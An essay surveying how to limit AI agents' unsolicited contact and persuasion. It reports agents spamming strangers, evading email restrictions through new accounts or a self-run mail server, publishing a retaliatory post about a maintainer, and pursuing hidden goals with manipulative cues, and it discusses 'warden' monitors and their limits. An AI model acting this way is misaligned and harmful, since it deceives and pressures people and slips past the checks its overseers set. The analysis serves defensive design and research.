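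On 25 December 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 with the goal of doing random acts of kindness used Gmail to send six paragraphs of thanks and praise to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to Go's code, which brings up a version showing the author's email. Two other well-known programmers had received similar notes that morning. Pike replied in public that he couldn't remember being so angry. His address could be found because programmers sign their changes, but he had never agreed to hear from agents.

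The organisers of the AI Village first told the agents, in prompts and messages, to stop sending unsolicited email. They later added a tool for requesting approval. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must name the recipient and submit the text, and the organisers approve it only if it would give the recipient substantial value. They introduced this test after seeing that agents often overestimated the value of their outreach or didn't consider whether it had any. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first.

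The test is rightly based on the recipient's interest, though the organisers judge that interest on the recipient's behalf. The enforcement is weaker than it looks, because the agents still have access to their Gmail accounts and the system responds to a denial by prompting them not to send. A gate would hold the mail credentials itself and send only approved messages.

### Forwarding and shared recipients

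A contact grant can forbid delegation, but it can't stop the holder from acting for someone else. Lemmer-Webber points out that if Alice gives a tool to Bob alone, Bob can still set up a proxy that passes on requests from Mallet, whom Alice distrusts. Similarly, the clinic's marketing agent could ask the reminder agent to add a line about teeth whitening. Alice can log each use of the tool under Bob's name and revoke his access if there is trouble, even if the request came from Mallet. Forwarding requests also doesn't raise the message limit, because the grant allows two messages to one patient regardless of who asked for them.

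Contact is harder to limit when several agents have separate grants. If a clinic's reminder, billing and survey agents may each send a patient two messages a day, she can receive six without any agent exceeding its limit. The clinic can prevent this by giving each patient a single allowance, shared by all its agents and enforced at their common outbound channel. It should reserve enough of that allowance for reminders so that survey messages can't use it up.

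Nobody counts the messages a person receives from agents across organisations. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, describes two agents from different services, iLands and Organ, that each emailed the founder of the software company DB Pro. Kgomo also received an email from an iLands agent named Christopher, which offered to write a marketing memo. The email disclosed that its sender was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". A recipient still has to read the message before declining, and other companies' agents don't learn of a refusal sent to Christopher. In September 2026, Koebler reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that iLands agents were doing useless tasks and then asking for money. Only the recipient's own inbox receives messages from all these senders, so a limit on the total has to be applied there, as it is in *OcapPub*.

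### New accounts and public posts

Restricting one email account is no use if the agent can open another. Willison at first thought that the AI Village should have disabled the agents' email instead of instructing them, then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes an email from a sender that described itself as a Claude agent. The sender said it had full control of a rented server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It said it had set up its own mail server to write to Schneier, a security researcher, and that identity checks had not blocked it once in twenty hours. Nobody has verified these claims, but running a mail server on a rented machine is routine.

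Limiting whom an agent may contact therefore depends on limiting its other tools and network access. The clinic's agent needs no browser or command line, and its network access can be limited to the booking system, the memory service and the outbound gate. An agent that needs the open web is much harder to confine, since it can also send messages through comment boxes and contact forms. Postage would help on the receiving side. If it cost even a dollar to contact each stranger, an agent with $4.75 could reach at most four.

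An agent can also reach someone without having their address, by writing about them in public. In February 2026, an agent using the account name crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the request. The agent, which apparently ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh described the post, which was about 1,100 words long, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. It appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh took as good evidence that the agent was running on its own. The record did not establish whether its operator had told it to retaliate. The AI Incident Database lists the case along with a later post in which Shambaugh reports that the operator came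 forward.

Limiting the agent's messages to Shambaugh would not have stopped that post, which was addressed to the public. Publishing needs its own grant. A gate can't easily tell when a public text is about a particular person, but it can control where an agent publishes. An agent that proposes code changes needs to comment on its own requests, where maintainers can moderate what it writes, but it doesn't need a blog.

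## Why persuasion cannot be granted like access to a file

A contact grant limits who receives messages and how many they get, but not how a message affects the person who reads it. The clinic's agent could use its two texts to tell a patient when to come, or to frighten her into coming. A designer can give a program the one file it needs and withhold the rest. Doing the same with persuasion would mean allowing acceptable influence and blocking other kinds, so software would need some way to distinguish them.

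### Kinds of influence

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. They divide it by how it works:

- **Rational persuasion** has an open goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the case survives the person's own scrutiny.
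- **Manipulation** gets around a person's reasoning or weakens it, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.
- **Deception** is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Coercion differs from the other kinds of influence because it takes away a person's options instead of changing how she thinks about them. If the clinic's agent truthfully tells a patient that her test results expire in a month, that is rational persuasion. Telling her that the nurses will be hurt if she stays away is manipulation, and inventing a shortage of appointments is deception. "Confirm by six or I'll cancel your place" is coercion if the agent can cancel bookings. Ordinary permissions can prevent this coercion, because an agent that can't cancel bookings can only bluff, which is deception.

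Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to someone when an agent tries to subvert their reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. A patient whom the agent frightens into a useful check-up suffers process harm but not outcome harm. The EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes. It bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

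### Where the comparison with files fails

An agent has to make a call to open a file, and a gate can block that call. But it persuades someone by sending text through the same channel it uses to answer questions. If a patient asks whether she really needs the scan, any honest answer contains reasons that may change her mind, so a gate that blocked every message likely to change her mind would also block the answer.

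The effect also depends on the listener. A read-only file gives the same contents to every program with access to it, but an argument may persuade one reader and not another. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 Americans political texts and found that the effect of a model's training depended on readers' initial attitudes. A model is also less persuasive to people who perceive it as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Asking people how they felt about a conversation doesn't establish how much it influenced them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which an agent's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

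An argument also can't be revoked once someone has heard it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in participants' opinions remained a month after they talked about politics with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cutting off the agent after the conversation would not have removed that remaining change, much as revoking a program's access to a file does not erase the data it has already read. The rest of the change faded without intervention, so time partly limits an agent's influence, as revocation limits a program's access to files.

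The last difficulty is that an agent can use the same words to help, deceive or manipulate someone. Suppose it tells a patient, "The next free appointment is in six weeks." If she is deciding whether to rebook, this helps her if it's true and deceives her if it's false. It may also be true but chosen because the agent knows that delay makes her panic, while the agent leaves out a walk-in session tomorrow. Code can catch the lie by checking the sentence against the booking system. Catching the third case would require knowing what the agent omitted, how this patient reacts to delay, and why the agent picked that fact.

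### What made political arguments persuasive

Even if designers can't withhold an agent's ability to persuade, they might be able to limit whatever makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on what makes AI persuasive, with 19 models and 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers usually measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

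| Ingredient | Measured effect | Could a designer withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, compared with one 200-word message | 41% more persuasion with GPT-4o, 52% with GPT-4.5 | Yes, by sending only fixed messages |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 points more | Only by using a weaker model for everything |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 points more for open models, from 7.3 | Yes, if whoever runs the model agrees |
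| A prompt to supply facts and evidence | 10.6 points instead of 8.3 with a plain prompt | The prompt, yes; the facts, hardly |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 points more, from 8.5 | Yes, at the memory service |

Training methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompts by up to 27%. The most effective method used a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, this model scored at least twelve candidate replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. Training a model to imitate successful conversations produced no detectable gain.

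Developers can also change a model's persuasiveness through general training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. An agent could therefore become more persuasive after a model update, even if the company deploying it changed nothing.

The number of factual claims explained persuasiveness better than any psychological technique did. The researchers compared eight prompts, including ones for storytelling and for appeals to the listener's moral values. The facts-and-evidence prompt did best, while moral reframing did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the density of such claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. These figures don't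 prove that the facts caused the persuasion, because the prompts changed other things besides the number of claims. However, the same pattern appeared when training, rather than prompting, raised the number of claims.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Raters judged 81% of claims accurate overall. Given the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute that took part, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material. A filter that removed false claims would make an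 agent more honest, but these results give little reason to expect that it would make the agent less persuasive.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive factors. Such conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

### The useful ingredient is the persuasive one

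People consult an assistant because it can quickly produce a lot of relevant information, and that ability also made these models persuasive. Their persuasiveness can help people. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* attributes a model's success in talking people out of unfounded beliefs to the facts and evidence it assembled. Presenting the AI as a human expert did not weaken the effect. A gate that kept facts out of an agent's replies would stop it from correcting a patient who believes a scan will make her ill.

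Quantity is easier to limit than content, because software can count words and delay a reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested such limits on an AI they were comparing with elite competitive debaters, including world champions. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost at once. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points on the same 100-point scale. The researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and its advantage disappeared.

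That is good evidence that volume and speed gave the AI its advantage, and code could apply the same limit. But the limited AI still matched the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. How much the limit gets in the way depends on the task. A reminder needs perhaps twenty words, so a clinic loses nothing by capping its agent's texts at fifty, but a patient who asks a general assistant about a new drug's side effects may need several hundred.

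### Conflicting results on personal data

Personal data seems ideal to withhold because the memory service can refuse to release it. It is less clear how much withholding it would weaken persuasion, and one prominent result has recently changed.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% relative to a human opponent who lacked them, which means it was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the details, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

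The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. This is the comparison that matters for withholding data, but it contained a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) puts the gain at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the data are consistent with either no benefit or a large one. The finding that GPT-4 with personal details outperformed humans still stands.

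Other experiments also disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. For political messages, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage from tailoring, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals, and personalised appeals raised more money in only one of them. In both, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

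The results may conflict partly because "personalised" means tailored to a reader's age in one experiment and to her personality in another. Sample size is another likely reason. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and a study of a few hundred people could easily miss an effect that small. A null result also proves little about better methods. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) point out in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their own null result came from a single model and a single way of prompting it.

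Withholding personal data would probably reduce the effect of political persuasion by about a twentieth. The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to restrict memory. But none of these experiments gave a model the kind of personal information a companion agent may have after a year, such as what its user is ashamed of or when she is loneliest.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

The political experiments measured persuasion of every kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set out to measure manipulation specifically. They divided it into propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change.

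Nine studies with 10,101 people covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model had a covert goal in both AI groups. In one group it was instructed to use specific manipulative cues, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

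Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced two choices that seemed to have real consequences. One was free, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other put part of their bonus payment at stake, for example through a donation or a trial of the supplement. The petitions, charities and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

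The percentages below come from the study's counts, pooled across countries. "Strengthened" means people who began neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured, then moved at least half the remaining distance towards it. "Switched" means people who began on the other side and crossed over.

| Domain and outcome | Goal and cues | Goal only | Cards | Did the AI groups differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
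| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: free action | 40% | 39% | 34% | No |
| Policy: money | 15% | 15% | 12% | No |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Finance: free action | 20% | 19% | 17% | No |
| Finance: money | 62% | 60% | 52% | No |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
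| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: free action | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |
| Health: money | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |

The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the model with only a covert goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants found the health conversations more repetitive and less helpful. The health cards were also unusually effective, possibly because they resembled reviews from other users. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. A test on British voters would therefore provide little evidence about how a model would affect Indian patients.

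To measure propensity, the researchers used a second language model to check every response from the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. At the lower rate, if cues occurred independently across responses, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one.

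Participants were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. These correlations with individual cues are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The efficacy figures show only how much more effect a conversation had than reading the cards, which were also one-sided. They also cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument, which is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

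### What this means for rules about wording

A filter that removed most of the manipulative wording from an agent's messages might leave the agent about as influential as before. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues were 71% rarer in one AI group than in the other, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the groups. This is only rough evidence about filters, because the groups' instructions differed in other ways and nobody tested an actual filter. If appeals to fear and guilt do reduce persuasion, removing them could even make an agent more effective.

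Detecting the cues is also hard. The language model that identified them was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Experts and laypeople showed no more than chance agreement on a small sample of the difficult cases, so human judgment did not provide a firm standard either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues observe that the cues "lack precise linguistic markers". A doctor's warning that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke is an appeal to fear in the everyday sense, and a clinic would want its agent to pass it on.

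A rule about wording can still limit process harm. If trying to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs her even when the attempt fails, fewer attempts are better even if outcomes stay the same. But a designer can't rely on such a rule to limit influence, because an agent could pass every check on its wording and still change as many minds as before.

### Restricting goals, training and prompts

The best reply is that a designer can control persuasion without controlling speech. People choose the agent's goal, prompt and training, and those choices are easier to restrict than its sentences. In Google DeepMind's study, both AI groups had a covert goal, and the goal seems to have mattered more than the instructions to manipulate. The study also included simulated policy conversations in which a second model played the participant. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model had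 a goal and instructions to use them, in 22.3% when it had only the goal, and in 1.9% when it only had to help the participant decide. Simulated participants drew out more cues than real ones, but removing the goal eliminated most of the cues without any filter.

Ordinary software can enforce part of this by assembling the prompt from approved text, recording every version and preventing the agent from editing it. Restrictions on training depend on the developer and don't bind anyone who trains a model independently, which takes few resources. Dalmiere and colleagues made a small open model more persuasive by training it on persuasive arguments, a method that had failed for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. The two teams used different data, and one tested written texts while the other tested conversations, so it remains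 uncertain which training methods to restrict.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of giving an AI assistant a hidden goal in everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

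The eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Users seldom gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was still only 0.068. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject, so they gave people much less exposure to the argument than a sustained discussion would.

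These results suggest that survey experiments exaggerate what a chatbot can do when its users choose the topics. They are less reassuring about an agent that raises the topic itself. The clinic's agent writes first, about a subject the clinic picked, to someone with a reason to read the message. Limits on outreach therefore probably limit persuasion too, because they reduce the opportunities to persuade that Velez and colleagues' assistant lacked. No experiment has tested this directly.

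Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by about 0.13), and they were less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other users did, so an individual's trust is a poor indicator of covert persuasion.

Restricting an agent's goals has two weaknesses as a form of least authority. First, it only makes the agent less likely to persuade people, whereas withholding a file makes the agent unable to read it. The agent can still write any sentence it could write before, and an attacker's text or a side effect of training could give it a new persuasive goal. Second, least authority usually protects a principal from its own programs, but here the principal may want the agent to pressure people. A clinic that loses money on missed appointments has a reason to give its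 agent a pushy prompt, which the patient can't see or revoke. Unless the developer or a regulator sets a limit, only the clinic's restraint limits the pressure.

The goal a clinic gives its agent matters even when the clinic has good intentions. An agent told to reduce missed appointments has a reason to use whatever works on each patient. Telling it instead to state the appointment time, answer questions and accept a cancellation removes that reason, though its answers may still change a patient's mind.

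## Ways to limit persuasion and how well they work

Software can't reliably separate fair influence from unfair, but a designer can still limit how much of its influence an agent gets to choose. The measures below are ordered from those that, like withholding a file, work whatever the model does, to those that don't restrict the agent and rely on the person it is talking to.

| Measure | What enforces it | Main cost | How it fails |
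|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message templates | Code at the outbound gate | Staff handle anything unusual | A template can itself mislead or frighten |
| Restricted topics and goals | Code that assembles the prompt, then the model's compliance | Useful questions go unanswered | The agent applies pressure on a permitted topic |
| Separating the adviser from whoever profits | Contracts or law, plus code that withholds sales data | Somebody else pays for the advice | The incentive returns through the prompt or training |
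| Restricted access to persuasion-trained models | Whoever holds the model | Beneficial persuasion becomes harder | Ordinary models persuade well enough |
| Checks on outgoing text | Rules or a second model at the gate | Delays and blocked honest messages | Subtle manipulation passes |
| Advice to the recipient | The recipient's judgement | False alarms | The recipient ignores good warnings or heeds bad ones |
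| User education | Nothing during the conversation | The user's time | The user resists honest advice too, or forgets the lesson |

### Eight approved messages

Suppose the clinic's staff write eight text messages, and the agent can contact a patient only by submitting a number from one to eight. One message states the appointment time, another adds directions, and a third explains how to rebook. Ordinary code inserts the time from the booking system and sends the message. The gate rejects any other input, so neither an attacker's email nor a flaw in the model's training can make the agent send a patient new wording.

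Information theory offers a way to measure how much discretion the agent has left. A choice among *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among eight messages conveys at most 3 bits. Much of written English is predictable from what came before, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character adds between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. At roughly one bit per character, a 600-character text conveys about 600 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so replacing free text of that length with a choice among eight messages cuts the agent's options from about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ to eight.

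This limits influence because tailoring a message takes information. To play on one patient's fear of bad news and another's guilt about wasting the nurses' time, an agent has to put something about each patient into her message. With 3 bits, it can sort patients into at most eight groups, and it can't mention a divorce or a remark someone made in distress. Templates also rule out extended conversation, which was considerably more persuasive than a single message in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

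The agent may have other choices that convey information. The clinic's contact grant runs from five o'clock on Wednesday to 10:30 on Thursday and excludes the night, which leaves 210 minutes for sending. If the agent could pick the minute, it could convey up to 7.7 more bits, more than twice as much as through its choice of message. Most of those minutes would make no difference to a patient, but a text at the end of the evening might reach her when she is tired and alone. Code should therefore set the time as well. The templates also shouldn't contain a blank for the model to fill in, since that would allow free text again.

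Limiting the agent to eight messages does not make those messages fair, because bits measure how much the agent chooses, not how strongly the words affect a reader. Suppose the staff wrote only one message, "Patients who skip this test may die of something we could have treated," and the agent sent it to everyone. The agent's choice would convey zero bits, but every patient would still receive a frightening text. The choice among templates can also be unfair, because 3 bits are enough to send the sternest message to the most anxious patients. A clinic could also try its templates on thousands of people and keep whichever one most reduced missed appointments, even if it worked by frightening them.

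Templates make fairness easier to check, because staff, a patients' group or a regulator can read eight messages in a few minutes, before any patient receives one. The clinic can also have code pick the message from facts in the booking, such as whether the patient is new, so that the agent makes no choice. But an agent limited to templates can't answer questions. If a patient texts back "Will it hurt?", a nurse has to reply.

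### Topics, goals and who profits

A general assistant can't work from templates, so its designer has to restrict its topics and goals. Code can lock the prompt that sets these restrictions, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow them. They are still worth having, since removing a covert goal eliminated most manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's simulated conversations.

Limits on topics do little to prevent pressure within a permitted topic. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave assistants hidden goals in four decision-making tasks. One assistant advised on hiring and favoured the weaker candidate, while another acted as a broker and favoured a high-fee fund. Both could steer users without changing the subject, so a list of permitted topics would not have stopped them. Such a list may also prevent the clinic's agent from telling a patient whether she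 can eat before her test.

A better limit for the broker would be to separate the adviser from whoever profits from the sale. An agent that never sees the fees can't deliberately favour the fund with the highest one, and a gate can withhold a fee schedule as easily as a patient's record. But if the company that sells the funds also writes the prompt, it can tell the agent which fund to recommend. Real separation therefore depends on contracts, ownership or law. The user could pay for her own adviser, or an organisation with no stake in the sale could provide one if someone covered the cost.

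A companion app that charges a subscription profits whenever its user stays, so it has a conflict of interest in every conversation, even when it isn't trying to make a particular sale. The clinic has a similar conflict over missed appointments. It could limit its own agent to supplying facts and let an assistant chosen by the patient weigh the reasons. Wachowiak and colleagues varied their assistants' goals but not who ran them, so we can't tell from their experiment how much this arrangement would help.

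### Models trained to persuade

A developer can host a model trained to persuade, such as the one that picked replies for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, only on its own servers. The developer can then decide who uses the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. This is ordinary access control, and it would work as well for a model as for a database.

The restriction has limited effect because other people can build substitutes, as Dalmiere and colleagues did, and developers can't recall a model once they have published it. Many harmful uses may not need special training. When Wachowiak and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, an off-the-shelf Google model, secretly promote a choice, people made that choice 65.4% of the time without a countermeasure. Some might have made it without persuasion, but the figure is high enough to suggest that controlling specialised models would leave much of the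 problem in place. The restriction would also hinder health agencies that wanted to use a persuasive model to correct false beliefs about vaccines.

### Checks on outgoing text

A gate can check each reply before the recipient sees it. Rules work well for claims that code can look up, such as the date of the next free appointment. Manipulation is harder to catch, partly because manipulative wording is only weakly linked to changes in belief. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to build detectors and concludes that overt persuasion by AI is relatively easy to identify, but subtle cues are still hard to detect. A strict filter would also block some honest warnings.

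A gentler check is to send the text with a label instead of blocking it. Labels are easy to add, but they describe the source without helping readers judge the argument. Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which messages could remain persuasive even when readers knew that an AI wrote them or that they might be biased.

### A second model that advises the user

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a second model, which they call a warden, that reads the user's conversation with the assistant. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either sends nothing or sends the user a private note explaining what looks manipulative and what to do about it. This gives the user more help than a label but still blocks nothing. The warden can't see the assistant's private reasoning or change its messages. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the assistant's.

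In one study, 120 people recruited online made four decisions each, after conversations of 9 to 11 turns with an assistant. Some of them had a warden. For each person, the assistant was honest in two of the four tasks, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two. Across all four tasks, the warden reduced the success rate of assistants with hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%.

| Decision | The hidden goal | Reduction with a warden | Statistically significant? |
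|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points | No |
| What files a coding agent may use | The user's whole home directory | 39 points | Yes |
| Which strategy to present to a board | A risky strategy with a worse likely payoff | 38 points | Yes |
| Which of three funds to buy | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Yes |

The hiring result may be due to chance. Without a warden, the hiring assistant succeeded about as often as the other assistants, but the warden was worse at warning people about it. With honest hiring assistants, the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. One possible reason is that the warden had less to check in hiring. A request for someone's whole home directory is plainly too broad for a website project, and anyone can calculate a fund's expected return, but two people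 can reasonably disagree about a candidate.

The warden also made people less likely to choose well when the assistant was honest, by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the investment task, it sometimes treated a sound recommendation as manipulation, and it reinforced some users' existing worries about the worst case. Its other false alarms were less harmful. When an honest coding agent asked for access to the website folder, users with a warden often offered specific files or pasted the text instead. That counted as a failure for the assistant, although the user had only granted a narrower permission. In the board task, the warden moved people towards the better choice even when the assistant was honest.

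It is unclear whether people changed their decisions because the notes' content persuaded them or because simply having a warden put them on guard. Wachowiak and colleagues studied this in 16,212 simulated conversations in which models played the users. In one comparison, the success rate of assistants with hidden goals was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concerns than when it sent only a fixed warning. But the simulated users followed warnings much more closely than real people did, so this is weak evidence about human readers.

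The simulations also suggest that a warden needn't be as capable as the model it monitors. Assistants with hidden goals succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as strong as the assistant. A recipient might therefore run a small warden on her own device instead of sending every conversation to a second company. But the assistants had no instructions for getting past a warden, and a determined adversary could tell her that her warden is overcautious.

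### When false alarms outweigh the benefit

A warden's value depends on how many conversations involve an adversary. Let *p* be that share. In *N* conversations, the study's average effects imply

bad outcomes prevented = 0.350 × *pN*

good outcomes lost = 0.086 × (1 − *p*)*N*.

If 1% of 10,000 conversations are adversarial, the warden prevents 0.350 × 100 = 35 bad outcomes and loses 0.086 × 9,900 ≈ 850 good ones, or about 24 good outcomes lost for each bad one prevented. If good and bad outcomes count equally, the warden breaks even when the adversarial share *p* satisfies 0.350*p* = 0.086(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 20%. In the simulations, the warden reduced adversarial success by 22.3 percentage points and honest success by 14.8, so the break-even share would be about 40%.

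The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The study's averages apply to other conversations, each of which leads to a single decision.
- Preventing a bad outcome is worth exactly as much as losing a good one costs.
- People respond to the warden in the same way however often it is wrong. In practice, someone who received mostly false alarms might stop reading the notes, which would reduce both the benefit and the cost.
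- The 8.6-point cost is accurate. It comes from only about 240 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be close to zero or about twice as large. A cost of 1 point would put the break-even share near 3%, and a cost of 17 points would put it near 33%.

Preventing a bad outcome and preserving a good one often shouldn't be weighted equally. Losing one's savings to a fraudulent broker is far worse than picking the second-best of three decent funds. At a 1% adversarial share, the warden would be worthwhile if preventing a bad outcome mattered more than 24 times as much as preserving a good one. Losing some of the "good" outcomes was also harmless, as when users offered a few files instead of a folder.

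Wardens therefore make most sense where adversaries are common or the stakes are high, for example when a stranger's agent asks for money. If the study's average applied to the clinic's 40 honest reminders a day, a warden would put off about three patients daily and prevent almost nothing. Showing only the most serious warnings might improve the balance, though nobody has tested this on people. In the simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk notices about assistants with hidden goals as about honest ones, but more medium-risk notices about honest assistants.

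### Teaching people how models work

Educating people about AI persuasion doesn't require the cooperation of the agent's operator, though it doesn't limit the agent itself. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a roughly 15-minute game in which the player plays a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates sample answers, and finally picks which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Some of the examples show how models learn to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

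The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with one of three agents running on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means and for no stated cause, and the third helped book a hotel while giving priority to certain hotels labeled "Featured". The game reduced the odds that a participant would be persuaded by the agent by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). This is a smaller effect than a 42% drop in the number of people persuaded. Someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded would have about a 37% chance after playing.

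The confidence interval nearly reaches 1, so the true effect could be very small. The game also appeared to make all three agents less successful, including the one raising money for charity. Education can therefore have the same drawback as a warden, because people who become more careful about AI may also resist good advice.

Players showed some signs of telling the agents apart. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had played the game promised more to the charity on average than those who had watched the video ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these groups were small, and participants knew that nobody would actually take their money. The game raised players' ratings of their own AI literacy, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI explained their greater resistance. Fan and colleagues measured resistance soon after the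 game, so the effect may not last.

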